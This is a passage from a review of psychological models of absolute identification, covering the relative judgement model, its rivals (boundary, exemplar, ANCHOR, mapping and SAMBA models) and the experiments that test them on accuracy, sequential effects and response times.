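Assimilation and contrast follow from the way each tone enters the sum. When the feedback is correct, Fₙ₋₁ equals Sₙ₋₁, and collecting the terms for each tone gives

Rₙ = (1/λ)Sₙ + [1 − (1 − α₁)/λ]Sₙ₋₁ − [(α₁ − α₂)/λ]Sₙ₋₂ − [(α₂ − α₃)/λ]Sₙ₋₃ − … + ρσZ

This is easiest to follow when λ is 1. The last tone then has a weight of +1 through the feedback and −1 because the listener measures the new tone from it, so these cancel. But the last tone was also the newer member of the previous difference, which carries over into the current judgement with a weight of α₁. This leaves the last tone with a weight of +α₁, which produces assimilation.

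The tone two trials back was the older tone in that previous difference, so it gets a weight of −α₁. It was also the newer tone in the difference before that, which adds +α₂. Since α₁ is larger than α₂, the sum is negative, which means contrast. The same argument applies to every tone further back.

With the values from the 2005 experiment, the weights are as follows.

| Tone | Weight in the response |
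|---|---|
| Current | 1.041 |
| One trial back | 0.076 |
| Two trials back | −0.011 |
| Three trials back | −0.026 |
| Four trials back | −0.023 |
| Five trials back | −0.020 |
| Six trials back | −0.036 |

Before the listener applies the boundaries, the response is about 0.7 higher after tone 10 than after tone 1 (0.076 × 9 = 0.68). The tone two trials back has almost no effect, and contrast is stronger three and four trials back, as in the students' answers. The relatively large weight six trials back is probably an artefact, because the fit used only five values of α and the sixth tone back therefore has no further difference to offset its negative weight.

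The weights always add up to 1, so if every tone in a sequence moved up by one rank, every response would also move up by one.

The model does not produce assimilation for every value of λ. The weight on the last tone is positive only if λ is greater than 1 − α₁, which is 0.888 when α₁ is 0.112. The values that best fit the accuracy data of Luce, Nosofsky, Green and Smith (α₁ of 0.069 and λ of 0.860) make this weight −0.08, which is the wrong sign because listeners in that experiment showed assimilation. The ends of the scale cut some errors short, which may also add some assimilation. Still, a good fit to accuracy in one experiment and to assimilation in another does not prove that one set of values can produce both.

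The algebra also shows how close the model is to its predecessor. With λ at 1, the average response reduces to

Sₙ + α₁ × (Sₙ₋₁ − M)

where M is a weighted average of the older tones. The account that Holland and Lockhead gave, in which the memory of the last tone drifts towards older ones, leads to the same expression, with α₁ as the amount of drift. So the average answers can't easily tell us whether people confuse magnitudes or differences. The practical gain is flexibility. Drifting memories must make the tone two trials back the strongest source of contrast, but the 2005 equation also allows the contrast to peak further back.

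This similarity weakens the objection about tone 2 following tone 3. Suppose the older tones averaged 5.5. With the fitted values, Rₙ then averages 1.67, which is below 2, so the contamination in the newer model also pushes the answer away from 3. If the listener simply rounded, the answer would be "one" on 35% of these trials and "three" on 3%. Spreading the boundaries outwards lowers "one" to 6% and raises "three" to 15%, so the errors lean towards the last tone. The spread boundaries correct the prediction in this case, and they could do the same for the older account.

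### How one source of noise gives the bow and the limit

The mapping noise is smaller for tones at the ends of the set, because they usually leave fewer possible answers. If the current tone is number 1, it sounds lower than the previous tone, unless that was also number 1. This leaves one possible answer after tone 2, two after tone 3, and nine after tone 10. The average over all ten possible previous tones is 4.6. If the current tone is number 5, nine answers are left after either tone 1 or tone 10, and the average is 6.6.

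| Current tone | 1 or 10 | 2 or 9 | 3 or 8 | 4 or 7 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of answers left | 4.6 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Average noise (standard deviation) | 0.99 | 1.17 | 1.30 | 1.38 | 1.43 |

The noise rises gradually from the ends of the range to the middle, so accuracy falls gradually, as it does in people. At the very ends, a listener can also err in only one direction, which adds the sharp peaks in accuracy.

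The bow deepens in larger sets for the same reason. With six tones, the average noise is about 0.58 at the ends and 0.79 in the middle. With two tones, there is never more than one answer left, so the noise stays at 0.216. Ignoring contamination, the listener then makes a mistake on about 1% of trials.

The limit on information also comes from ρ. Because the noise is proportional to the number of answers left, the listener's error is always about 22% of the remaining range. After tone 3 in a set of ten, there are seven answers above it and the error is 1.5 places. After tone 6 in a set of twenty, there are fourteen answers above it and the error is 3 places. Finer labels therefore don't help the listener place the tone more exactly within the range, so the information transmitted stops growing.

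Widening the steps between tones doesn't help either, because the model represents the difference between two tones as a number of steps. Tone 5 is two steps above tone 3 whether each step is 6% or 12%, and the noise depends on the number of possible answers, not on the distance in hertz.

The same parts of the model explain the advantage of repeats and small steps. After a repeat, ρ is 1 and little error remains. If a listener hears tones 4, 5 and 5, the model identifies the final tone correctly on about 96% of trials. A run of small steps helps further because small earlier differences contaminate the current one less. This agrees with Nosofsky's findings.

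### How well the model fits the 2005 experiment

Stewart and colleagues first fitted the average answers of their 119 students, using the same eight values for all three set sizes. Five of the values were for contamination, and the other three were λ, σ and c. A computer searched for the values that gave the smallest squared differences between the model's predictions and four sets of results: how often people used each number, which answers they gave to each tone, how their errors depended on the last tone, and how their errors depended on tones up to six trials back. The researchers chose how much weight to give each set of results, but other weightings led to much the same values.

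They measured the fit with r², the share of the variation in the data that the predictions account for.

| Result | r² |
|---|---|
| How often people used each number | 0.98 |
| Answers to each tone | 0.98 |
| Errors by current and last tone | 0.89 |
| Errors by tones one to six trials back | 0.94 |
| d′ for neighbouring tones | 0.88 |

The search did not use the d′ data, so 0.88 measures how well the model predicts something it was not adjusted to match.

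The researchers also fitted the model to each student separately, choosing the values that made that student's answers most likely. The median σ (0.227) and median λ (0.959) were close to the group's values, and half the students had a σ between 0.192 and 0.280. With these individual fits, the model predicts a bow, assimilation and contrast for every student, including the 19 who did not show all three, though chance variation in 840 answers could hide a weak effect.

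Stewart and colleagues fairly call the result an existence proof, meaning that one model with one set of parameter values can produce all the main effects at once. They didn't fit rival models to the same answers, so the high r² values can't show that their model is the best account.

The model also did well on older data sets, which the researchers fitted separately. The r² was 1.00 for Pollack's measurements of information against set size and 0.95 for Lacouture and Marley's accuracy data. But the 2005 paper treats the mapping noise as the same in every experiment, while the best-fitting σ ranges from 0.064 for Pollack's data to 0.297 for the tones of Brown, Neath and Chater. Part of that range may mean little, because some of these data sets hardly constrain σ. Even so, the fits don't support the idea that one fixed amount of noise limits people in every task.

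### Where the model falls short

The paper that introduced the model lists several of its failures. The most persistent is that people separate tone 1 from tone 2, and tone 9 from tone 10, better than the model predicts, so the predicted bow in d′ is too shallow. With parameter values chosen to fit accuracy, r² for d′ was only 0.60 for Lacouture and Marley's data and 0.63 for Luce and colleagues' data. Stewart found the same weakness when he fitted individual answers in four data sets instead of averages.

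Stewart and colleagues suggest two possible changes to the model. The noise might grow more than proportionally with the number of answers left, which would reduce accuracy more for the middle tones. Or listeners might remember the end tones over two or three trials, or even keep them in long-term memory. The drawback of the second change is that it would bring back some of the long-term magnitude memory that the model was meant to do without.

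The model also doesn't predict response times. People respond faster to tones at the ends of a set, and several rival models predict this. One proposed extension lets the remaining answers compete, with evidence building up for each until one reaches a threshold. A complete test is impractical because ten tones and effects from the last five trials give a million possible sequences, and measuring response times properly would take about a hundred repetitions of each, or 100 million trials. The proposed alternative is to look only at the current tone.

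Braida and Durlach's loudness experiment showed that spacing matters when stimuli are close together, contrary to the model's prediction. The students in 2005 also did slightly better with the wider steps, but the main fit averaged the two spacings. To handle the loudness data, an extended model adds random error to the perception of each tone, which matters when steps are small and becomes negligible when they are large. With one set of values, this model reproduces how information rises and then levels off as the steps widen, but its mapping noise is then only 0.025, about a ninth of the value for the students. It also keeps the perceptual error constant, while Nosofsky found signs that this error grows as the range widens.

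The model also fails to fit two further results. People identify a tone better when they last heard it two trials ago than when they heard it longer ago, but the model doesn't predict this advantage because it has no memory beyond the last tone. This suggests that people sometimes judge a tone against the one before last, an idea that Stewart built into his 2007 revision. The model does correctly predict the large gain in d′ that the students showed when a tone was close to the last one, but it predicts a similar gain for the loudness experiment of Luce and colleagues, where the gain was slight.

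### Whether people can judge the size of a difference

The model assumes that listeners judge how large a difference is instead of relying on a memory for magnitudes. Laming (2023), in *Autocorrelation in category judgement*, objects that this is still an absolute judgement, of differences instead of tones. In his view, a listener can tell whether a tone is greater than, less than, or about the same as the last one, but any estimate of the distance is very uncertain when the distance is large.

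He tested four people on ten loudness levels, spaced 4 decibels apart, with 3,000 trials in each condition. Without feedback, when the same tone came twice in a row, the correlation between the two answers ranged from 0.52 to 0.74 across the four listeners. When successive tones were far apart in loudness, the correlation was much weaker and sometimes negative. Laming argues that if people could measure differences reliably, the correlation would be equally strong however far apart the tones were.

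His alternative looks similar to the 2005 equation:

Rₙ = Rₙ₋₁ + Bₙ(Sₙ − Sₙ₋₁) + εₙ

Bₙ is a multiplier that varies at random from trial to trial, and εₙ is a separate random error. If Bₙ averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, it adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.6 places to a step of two places, and 2.4 to a step of eight. Errors in this equation would accumulate without limit over a long series, so Laming also assumes that the listener leans towards an expected answer, which adjusts gradually to the tones heard so far.

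Both models predict more noise after larger steps on average. In the 2005 model this happens because a large step up can only start from a low tone, which leaves many answers open. The models differ when the previous tone is held fixed. After tone 5, the 2005 model predicts equal noise for tones 6 and 10, since five answers remain for each, while Laming's equation predicts far more for tone 10. Holland and Lockhead had already found that, after tone 1 or 2, answers to tones 6 to 10 varied more than answers to tones 1 to 4. This favours Laming's equation, although answers to the lowest tones would vary less under either model because they have less room for error.

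The correlations are weaker evidence against the 2005 model for the procedure it describes, in which listeners learn the correct answer after each trial. They were much smaller when Laming used that procedure, and his equation for the influence of earlier tones also failed to fit the data from two of the four listeners.

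## Models that use a long-term memory for magnitudes

The rivals of the relative judgement model assume that the listener judges each tone against a standard held in long-term memory, but they differ on what that standard is. In some, it is a set of boundaries between the labels. In others, it is a remembered example of every tone, or of only the lowest and highest tones. The choice of standard largely determines how well a theory explains the limit on information, the bow and the influence of earlier tones.

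### Boundaries on an inner scale

In 1927 the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that the same stimulus produces a slightly different impression each time. Warren Torgerson later extended the idea to ordered sets, such as ten tones of increasing magnitude. The impressions of each tone form a bell curve with standard deviation σ on an inner scale. The listener remembers nine boundaries on that scale, called criteria, and answers with the number of the region where the impression falls.

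Suppose neighbouring tones lie one unit apart, the boundaries lie halfway between them and σ is 0.7. The model then predicts that a listener names a middle tone correctly on 52% of trials and an end tone on 76%, because an impression beyond the last tone still leads to the right answer. Adding more tones to the same range shrinks the regions while the noise stays the same, so the information levels off, as it does for real listeners. But doubling the spacing raises the predictions to 85% in the middle and 92% at the ends. Real listeners gain far less once they can easily tell neighbouring tones apart, and Laming concludes from Braida and Durlach's loudness experiment that the model must be wrong.

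That criticism applies to the version with constant noise. Durlach and Braida's own version, from 1969, adds a second error, which arises when the listener relates the impression to the general context of recent tones. They assumed that this error grows in proportion to the range of the set. If the two errors are independent, their variances add:

σ² = β² + (G × W)²

β is the sensory noise, W is the range on the inner scale and G is a constant. Take β as 1 and G as 0.1. With a range of 9 units, σ is 1.35 and the whole set spans 6.7 standard deviations. With a range of 90 units, σ is 9.06 and the set spans 9.9. However wide the range, the span can never exceed 10, so ten tones never lie more than 1.1 standard deviations apart. This gives the right plateau, although Stewart and colleagues object that Durlach and Braida gave no psychological reason for the proportional noise.

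In 1984 Braida and colleagues added an explanation of the bow, in which the listener remembers an anchor at each end of the range and counts steps from an anchor with an imprecise measuring unit. Errors accumulate with each step, so the listener places tones near an anchor more precisely than tones in the middle.

None of this explains why earlier tones affect answers. A 1980 analysis by Purks, Callahan, Braida and Durlach suggested that they shift the boundaries. The researchers sorted answers by the previous tone and fitted the boundaries separately for each group. The bell curves stayed the same distance apart, but the boundaries moved away from the previous tone, which produces assimilation. After tone 8, for example, the boundaries below 8 sit lower than usual, so tone 6 is more likely to land in the region for "seven".

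In Michel Treisman's 1985 model, two opposing processes move the boundaries. Tracking pushes them away from the latest impression, because objects tend to persist and the same answer will probably be right again. Stabilising pulls them towards recent impressions, where they can separate the most stimuli. Tracking is stronger but fades faster, so answers lean towards the last tone and away from older ones.

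Treisman's model fits the details less well. Its boundaries move less the further they are from the impression, so assimilation should be strongest between similar tones, but listeners show the most assimilation between dissimilar ones. Stabilising also grows with the range, so it should eventually outweigh tracking as the steps widen, but the students in the 2005 experiment showed no such change. The model also wrongly predicts almost equal accuracy for all tones except the two at the ends.

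Luce, Green and Weber proposed a different change to the boundary model in 1976. In their account, a band of attention with a fixed width moves over the range, and tones inside it produce less variable impressions. A wider range leaves more tones outside the band. If the band also spends more time at the ends of the range and near the last tone, the model explains the bow and the benefit of small steps. It doesn't explain a bias, since less variable impressions don't shift answers in either direction.

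### A stored example of every tone

Exemplar models assume that the listener remembers the magnitude of each tone together with its label. In Robert Nosofsky's version, the similarity between the current tone and a stored one falls with the distance d between them:

similarity = e^(−c × d)

where c sets how sharply similarity drops. The chance of giving a label is the similarity to that label's example, divided by the sum of the similarities to all the examples.

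Suppose there are ten tones and similarity halves with each step between them. Tone 1 has a similarity of 1 to its own example and a total similarity of about 1 to the other nine, so the listener identifies it correctly about half the time. Tone 5 has close neighbours on both sides, so the listener identifies it correctly only 34% of the time. Doubling the spacing squares every similarity, so each step cuts it to a quarter instead of a half.

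| Accuracy for tone | 1 or 10 | 2 or 9 | 3 or 8 | 4 or 7 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original spacing | 50% | 40% | 36% | 35% | 34% |
| Double spacing | 75% | 63% | 61% | 60% | 60% |

The model produces a bow without any extra assumption, but the bow is nearly flat in the middle, and the model predicts far too much benefit from wider spacing. In 2002, Brown, Neath and Chater corrected the spacing effect by assuming that c shrinks as the range grows, but this is an added rule, much like Durlach and Braida's.

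Nosofsky's 1997 version also predicts response times. The stored examples race to be retrieved, and each retrieval adds a point to one label and takes a point from the others, until one label reaches a threshold. The bow comes partly from an assumption that impressions of the end tones vary less. The model has no mechanism for the influence of earlier tones.

Christopher Kent and Koen Lamberts proposed another explanation of response times in 2005. In their model, the listener gathers information about the tone piece by piece and stops when it favours one label strongly enough. Middle tones resemble more of the stored examples, so the listener needs longer. The model reproduces the bow in both accuracy and speed. It can be tested by cutting the sound short. If the delay comes from gathering information about the sound, this should shrink the difference in speed between middle and end tones.

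Guest, Kent and Adelman, in *The relative importance of perceptual and memory sampling processes*, tested this with 64 people and eight tones. In one condition the tone stopped after half a second, and in the other it continued until the person answered. Answers to the middle tones were equally delayed in both conditions. They then tested three people for 8,400 trials each with tones lasting 10 to 300 milliseconds, and played noise before and after each tone to stop any lingering echo. Accuracy stopped improving once tones lasted about 60 to 100 milliseconds, but the delay for middle tones was about the same at the shortest durations.

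Guest and colleagues therefore added a slower process in which the listener retrieves information from memory, and each piece counts only once the listener has both heard it and retrieved it. For one participant, the fitted rates imply that half the pieces arrive from the sound within about 13 milliseconds, while retrieving half of them from memory takes roughly a third of a second. The revised model produces the delay for middle tones at every duration. Overall, it fits only slightly better than the old one for two of the three participants, and for the third it misses the effect of duration on accuracy. Guest and colleagues also had to let c vary with spacing and set size, and they didn't try to model assimilation or contrast.

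### Retrieving one anchor and correcting it

Petrov and Anderson, in *The Dynamics of Scaling*, assume that the person retrieves only one stored example. Their model, ANCHOR, builds on a general theory of memory called ACT-R. Each stored example, called an anchor, links a magnitude to a label. The person is more likely to retrieve an anchor if its magnitude is close to the current one and if they have used its label often or recently. They then compare the two magnitudes and correct the label if the magnitudes clearly differ.

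In Petrov and Anderson's experiments, people judged the distance between two dots. The nine distances ran from 275 to 675 pixels in steps of 50. Suppose the dots are 525 pixels apart, which is distance 6, and the last answer was "seven". The person may retrieve the anchor for 7 because it was used recently, then notice that the distance is too small for a 7 and answer "six". If this correction fails, the person answers "seven" again, an error towards the previous answer. After each trial, the retrieved anchor moves slightly towards the new magnitude and its label becomes easier to retrieve.

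This learning lets ANCHOR account for effects that other models leave out. Petrov and Anderson showed people some blocks with mostly short distances and others with mostly long ones. People's answers leaned towards the end of the scale where most of the distances fell when they received feedback, and away from it when they did not. ANCHOR reproduces this reversal because frequent use makes the labels at the crowded end easier to retrieve, while movement of the anchors pushes answers the other way. Feedback suppresses the second tendency by tying each anchor to the correct distance.

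ANCHOR accounts less well for the effects of trial order. Stewart and colleagues ran it 200 times with Petrov and Anderson's best-fitting parameter values. It produced assimilation on average, but the error did not grow with distance from the previous stimulus, as it does in people. It also produced assimilation to stimuli two or more trials back, where people show contrast. ANCHOR makes a recent label more likely to be repeated, rather than shifting every answer towards it. It also produces no bow in d′.

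### Two anchors and a fixed scale between them

The mapping model that Yves Lacouture and A. A. J. Marley developed in 1995 and 2004 needs only two remembered magnitudes, a lower anchor L and an upper anchor U. The listener converts an impression x into a position between them:

z = (x − L) / (U − L)

The model then adds noise of a fixed size to z. Ten evenly spaced tones with anchors at the two end tones lie 0.11 apart on this scale, whether they span 9 decibels or 54. Twenty tones lie 0.05 apart. So in the model, wider spacing doesn't make the tones easier to identify, and adding tones brings them closer together until the noise makes them hard to tell apart.

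A small network converts the position into a strength for each possible answer. The strengths follow a quadratic curve across the set and give the end tones an advantage. Evidence for each answer then accumulates at a rate that depends on that answer's strength. The first answer to reach a threshold is the response, so the model predicts how long answers take.

The mapping model captures the limit and the bow but does not explain assimilation or contrast. In 2004 Lacouture and Marley suggested ways to extend it to these effects. The listener might use previous stimuli in place of the end anchors, traces of earlier positions might mix with the current one, or some evidence might remain from the last answer.

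### SAMBA

Scott Brown (not the Gordon Brown who co-wrote the 2005 paper), Marley, Donkin and Heathcote combined several of these ideas in *An integrated model of choices and response times in absolute identification* (2008). Their model is called SAMBA, for selective attention, mapping and ballistic accumulation.

The attention stage comes from a model that Marley and Cook published in 1984. The listener keeps the whole range between the two anchors active in memory, as a row of elements. Pulses of attention land on the row at random, at a fixed total rate. Each pulse raises the activity of one element, and that activity then decays. To place a tone, the listener adds up the activity between the tone and an anchor.

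A simplified calculation that leaves out the decay shows why this produces errors. If the row receives 100 pulses on average, a tone one tenth of the way up the range has about 10 pulses between it and the lower anchor, and random variation gives that count a standard deviation of 3.2, or 3% of the range. A tone halfway up has about 50 pulses and a standard deviation of 7.1, or 7% of the range. Neighbouring tones are 11% of the range apart in a set of ten but 5% apart in a set of twenty. Widening the range doesn't add pulses. The bow and the limit therefore both come from a fixed supply of attention.

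The mapping stage works much like the one in Lacouture and Marley's model. It compares the short-term estimate of the tone's position with long-term representations of the set and gives each label a strength.

In the last stage, each label has an accumulator that fills at a rate set by the label's strength, and the listener gives the label whose accumulator fills first. This race is called "ballistic" because the rates don't fluctuate randomly within a trial. Suppose an accumulator is full at 100 units. If the one for "five" fills at 100 units a second and the one for "six" at 90, the listener answers "five" after one second, plus the time needed to hear the tone and press the key. Accumulators for middle labels fill more slowly, so answers to middle tones take longer.

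In SAMBA, wider steps between tones can improve accuracy without producing faster answers. Noise in the estimated position can make the wrong label win, but it doesn't make the race between labels closer, because the model draws the noise only once on each trial. In an exemplar model, similarity drives both accuracy and speed, so people should also answer faster when the tones are easier to identify. Guest and colleagues tested three people at length. All three were more accurate with wider steps, but two of them answered faster with narrow steps when there were six tones and faster with wide steps when there were eight.

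SAMBA combines long-term memory with memory of the previous stimulus, which replaces one of the end anchors on some trials. If the last tone was number 4 and the new one is number 5, the listener on such a trial measures only one step, so little error builds up. The SAMBA paper reports that the model accounts for the standard results on choices, for response times, and for the influence of earlier trials on both. It also reports that the model needs few parameters and that their values stay consistent across data sets. The mapping noise in the relative judgement model, by contrast, had to vary almost fivefold between experiments.

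Guest and colleagues call SAMBA the benchmark because it explains the widest range of effects. Their judgement carries some weight because they work on a competing exemplar model. The original SAMBA does not link the length of a tone to accuracy, so they had to let the sensory noise shrink with longer exposure. They also note that SAMBA applies only to absolute identification, while exemplar models also cover tasks such as categorisation and visual search.

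### The comparison in the 2005 paper

Stewart and colleagues scored the models available when they wrote. The table gives part of their comparison.

| Model | Limit as the set grows | Limit as the range widens | Bow | Assimilation | Contrast | Response times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durlach and Braida | Yes | Yes | Yes, with end anchors | No | No | No |
| Treisman | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
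| Nosofsky, 1997 | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Kent and Lamberts | Possibly | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| ANCHOR | Possibly | Possibly | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Mapping model | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Relative judgement model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

They were defending their own relative judgement model when they chose the table's columns. There is no column for practice, although ANCHOR reproduces a small practice effect and the relative judgement model has no way to learn. "Possibly" means only that nobody had run the test. The table also gives the relative judgement model a plain "yes" for the bow, even though the model predicts too shallow a bow in d′. The marks for assimilation and contrast are harder to dispute, because the rival models either have no mechanism for these effects or predict the wrong pattern.

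Response times are a weakness of Stewart and colleagues' model. Brown, Marley and Lacouture raised this objection in *Is absolute identification always relative?* (2007), though they granted that the model predicts nearly all the classic results on choices. SAMBA, which appeared a year later, was meant to predict both choices and response times.

### Remembering comparisons

According to more recent theories, long-term memory may not have to contain any magnitudes. Srivastava, in *Memory of relative magnitude judgments informs absolute identification*, proposes that people keep a tone's magnitude only until the next tone arrives, compare the two, and store the result of the comparison. Similarly, a beam balance shows which of two weights is heavier, and roughly by how much, without measuring either one.

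Chandrasekaran, Srinivasan and Srivastava, in a later paper with the same title, turn the proposal into a rule for naming stimuli. Suppose a listener has compared every pair in a set of ten tones once. Tone 5 was higher in four of its nine comparisons, so its score is 4/9. Tone 3 scores 2/9. If the last tone was tone 3 and the new one is tone 5, the score has risen by 2/9. The listener has learned that one place on the scale usually corresponds to a change of 1/9, so they add two places to 3 and answer "five". This resembles the 2005 equation, except that the difference now comes from a store of past comparisons.

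The bow arises because the listener searches memory until further examples add little information. Comparisons involving tone 1 all agree, so the search ends quickly and the answer is usually right, while comparisons involving tone 5 conflict, so the search takes longer and errors are more common. Practice adds comparisons to memory. In a simulation with six stimuli, the model did better on the middle ones after 300 earlier samples than after 30.

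Chandrasekaran and colleagues also fit their model to data in which the same line length was harder to identify in a larger set. Because of computing time, they had to shrink the sets from 13, 20 and 30 lines to 5, 8 and 11, so the test is limited. They don't list assimilation or contrast among the effects the model reproduces. They argue that neither relative nor absolute models have a learning mechanism, but ANCHOR has one.

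In 2016, Chris Sims had proposed a different account of the same line-length data, in which people have a limited capacity for coding magnitudes and the noise in their memory adapts to the set they are working with. Chandrasekaran and colleagues ask how long-term a memory can be if its precision changes with every new set. This is a fair question for models that store each magnitude with fixed noise, but less of a problem for the mapping model and SAMBA. Those two models measure every stimulus as a position within the current range, so they already predict that a line will be harder to name in a larger set.

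Laming's 2025 book goes further than either proposal by extending his 1984 claim to all judgement. He starts from the finding that successive answers are most closely related when the same loudness is presented twice in a row, a pattern that appears in both his own loudness experiment and the 1977 data of Jesteadt, Luce and Green. A listener who used only a fixed inner scale would not show this pattern. But the pattern doesn't rule out models that combine a lasting scale with some influence from the previous trial, as SAMBA does.

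Laming also cites a 1928 experiment in which Wever and Zener asked people to judge lifted weights. Normally each trial began with a standard weight. When they left it out, people judged just as precisely. Laming suggests that the earlier weights took the place of the missing standard. A remembered boundary between heavy and light would explain the result equally well, so the experiment can't settle the dispute.

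### Between the two extremes

The theories are more alike than they sound. In his 2007 reply, Stewart let the model's listener sometimes judge a tone against the one two trials back, if that tone was much closer in magnitude than the previous one. If tones 9, 1 and 10 are played in that order, for example, the listener can compare tone 10 with tone 9. Letting the listener very occasionally use the tone three trials back improves the model's predictions after large jumps. Stewart notes that if the listener could use any earlier tone, the relative judgement model would in effect become an exemplar model with a long-term memory for magnitudes.

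He therefore describes a continuum, with very short-lived memories of magnitude at the relative end and very long-lived ones at the absolute end. The 2005 model is close to the relative end, and exemplar models are at the absolute end. SAMBA is in between, because it keeps two lasting anchors but sometimes replaces one of them with the previous stimulus.

Srivastava's proposal is hard to place on this line because its memories last but contain no magnitudes. Stewart and Matthews argue similarly, in *Relative Judgment and Knowledge of the Category Structure*, that people need lasting knowledge of how an unevenly spaced set is laid out to name its stimuli, but that this knowledge need not link particular magnitudes directly to labels. A listener might know, for instance, that the step from tone 5 to tone 6 is twice as large as the others without remembering what tone 5 sounds like.

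## Experiments that test the two kinds of model

Relative models and models with a long-term memory for magnitudes both contain values that researchers can adjust to fit people's answers. Matthews and Stewart (2009), in *The effect of inter-stimulus interval on sequential effects in absolute identification*, suspect that suitable values could make the leading models indistinguishable. Researchers have therefore changed the task in ways that should disrupt either comparison with the last stimulus or the use of long-term memory, but not both.

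### Switching between hisses and tones

In an experiment Stewart and Chater published in 2003, people identified eight loudness levels, each played at random as either a pure tone or white noise. If listeners judge each sound against a lasting standard, the previous sound can only distort their answers, so switching between noise and tone should improve accuracy if it weakens that distortion. If they judge each sound against the previous one, a switch should reduce accuracy, because it is hard to compare the loudness of noise and a tone.

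When the kind of sound changed, the previous sound had less influence on the answer, and people were less accurate than when they heard two sounds of the same kind in a row. Stewart and colleagues take this as evidence for relative judgement.

The result is weaker evidence than it first seems, because a model with a lasting standard predicts only a small gain. In the fit to the 2005 pitch data, the last tone has a weight of 0.076. Ranks in a set of ten have a standard deviation of 2.9, so the last tone typically shifts an answer by about 0.2 places, while the random error is more than 1 place. If the biases in loudness are of similar size, removing them would cut the variance of the errors by only about 3%. Even a small loss of accuracy from switching between kinds of sound would hide that gain. The result also fits SAMBA, the model with two end anchors, in which the listener sometimes uses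 the last stimulus as an anchor, because a hiss would be a poor anchor for a tone.

### Sorting tones into low and high

In 2004 Stewart and Gordon Brown asked listeners to sort tones into a low and a high category, which they could have done by remembering only the boundary between the two. Instead, the listeners' answers depended strongly on the order of the tones, and listeners were accurate only when comparing the new tone with the last one settled the question. For example, if the last tone was in the low category and the new one is lower, the new one must also be low. If the new one is higher, the comparison doesn't show which category it belongs to.

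The tone two trials back could also be enough to determine the answer. When it was nearer the boundary than the current tone, people were accurate whatever the last tone had been. They evidently remembered something about the earlier tone while they heard and answered another, but the 2005 model has no memory beyond the last tone.

Treisman's model, in which a remembered boundary moves away from each new tone, could produce part of this pattern, because listeners would be more likely to answer "low" after a low tone. But the boundary would have to be very unreliable to cause so many errors with only two categories.

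### Misleading feedback

The relative judgement model adds the perceived difference to the last label, so an error in that label should carry over into the next answer. Stewart and colleagues tested this with 19 students and ten tones from 200 to 1,490 Hz, each 25% higher than the one below. Each student answered 800 trials, and on 5% of them the label shown on the screen was one place too high or too low.

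In a typical case, the students heard tones 9, 3 and 5, and after tone 3 the screen showed either "3" or "4". The researchers placed a distant tone before the critical one so that the students wouldn't notice the deception.

A model with lasting standards doesn't use the last label, so in its basic form it predicts that false feedback has no effect on the next answer. But if listeners who are told that an answer was one too low shift all their labels up by one, false feedback would also raise the next answer under this model. This remapping account and the relative account therefore make different predictions only when the previous answer was wrong. The table gives the predicted shift in the next answer.

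| Last answer | Feedback | Relative judgement | Remapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | True | None | None |
| Right | One too high | Up by 1 | Up by 1 |
| One too low | True | None | Up by 1 |
| One too high | One too high, so it agrees with the answer | Up by 1 | None |

In the bottom row, the listener hears tone 3, answers "four" and sees "4" on the screen. The feedback matches the answer, so the listener has no reason to change which label goes with which tone. But if tone 5 comes next, a listener who adds two steps to the last label will answer "six".

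False feedback raised the next answer by 0.57 places on average, whether the previous answer had been right or wrong. The effect was larger after a wrong answer, the opposite of what remapping predicts, but that difference was not statistically reliable (p = 0.10). The decisive trials were also scarce, because each student saw only 40 false labels and the bottom row includes only those trials on which the student made a particular mistake.

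Stewart and colleagues compare the observed shift of 0.57 with a predicted shift of 1. The model's spread boundaries reduce that prediction to about 0.9 when answers are whole numbers, so the observed shift was a little under two thirds of the predicted one. They suggest that people sometimes judged the new tone relative to the tone two trials back, whose label was correct.

SAMBA can also reproduce the effect. As Stewart and Matthews describe it, the model completely readjusts the link between estimated magnitudes and labels to fit the false feedback. A label that is one too high then moves the whole scale up, even if the listener believes the last answer was right. According to Guest and colleagues, SAMBA assumes that feedback helps people keep the end anchors in memory.

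The 2005 paper had already discussed an explanation of this kind. If listeners realign the whole scale with every label, they are in effect judging each tone against the last one. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against a fixed link between magnitudes and labels, but it can't show whether listeners also remember the ends of the range.

### After a very large jump

In the relative judgement model, noise grows with the number of answers still possible, so the model predicts that tone 10 is harder to name after tone 1 than after tone 5. With parameters fitted to the 2005 student data and average tones earlier in the sequence, it predicts correct answers to tone 10 on about 55% of trials after tone 5 and 47% after tone 1.

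Brown, Marley and Lacouture checked this kind of prediction in *Is absolute identification always relative?*, using Lacouture's 1997 data on line length. People were most accurate after the largest jumps. Other parameter values brought the model closer to the data by moving the boundaries towards the middle, so that the end answers covered more of the scale. But the model then no longer produced a smooth bow in d′.

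Stewart replied that Brown and colleagues had fitted averages, which discard much of the information in the answers. He instead fitted the model to each person's trial-by-trial answers in data from Lacouture, Kent and Lamberts, the 2005 experiment, and a pitch experiment by Neath and Brown. In all four data sets, people did better after repeats and after the largest jumps than after medium jumps.

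| Data | People | Trials each | Accuracy after repeats and largest jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacouture, line length | 48 | 620 | Largest jumps better by 7 points |
| Kent and Lamberts, distance between dots | 3 | 4,000 | Largest jumps better by 3 points |
| Stewart and colleagues, pitch (ten tones) | 40 | 840 | Repeats better by 30 points |
| Neath and Brown, pitch | 60 | 134 | Repeats better by 13 points |

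Part of the advantage after large jumps comes from the bow, because the largest jumps always end on the smallest or largest stimulus, where people can err in only one direction. When Stewart fitted the original model to individual answers, the model predicted higher accuracy after large jumps and kept a smooth bow in d′. But it underestimated accuracy after large jumps in all four data sets, and for lengths and distances it also overestimated accuracy after repeats.

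He therefore revised the model in two ways. First, the threshold for treating a stimulus as a repeat, which was half a step in 2005, can now vary from person to person. A listener with a lower threshold recognises fewer repeats. Second, the model sometimes allows a comparison with the stimulus two trials back if it is much nearer, which he set at half the range of the set. The revised model fits the pitch data well and the other two data sets better than before, though its errors are still in the same directions.

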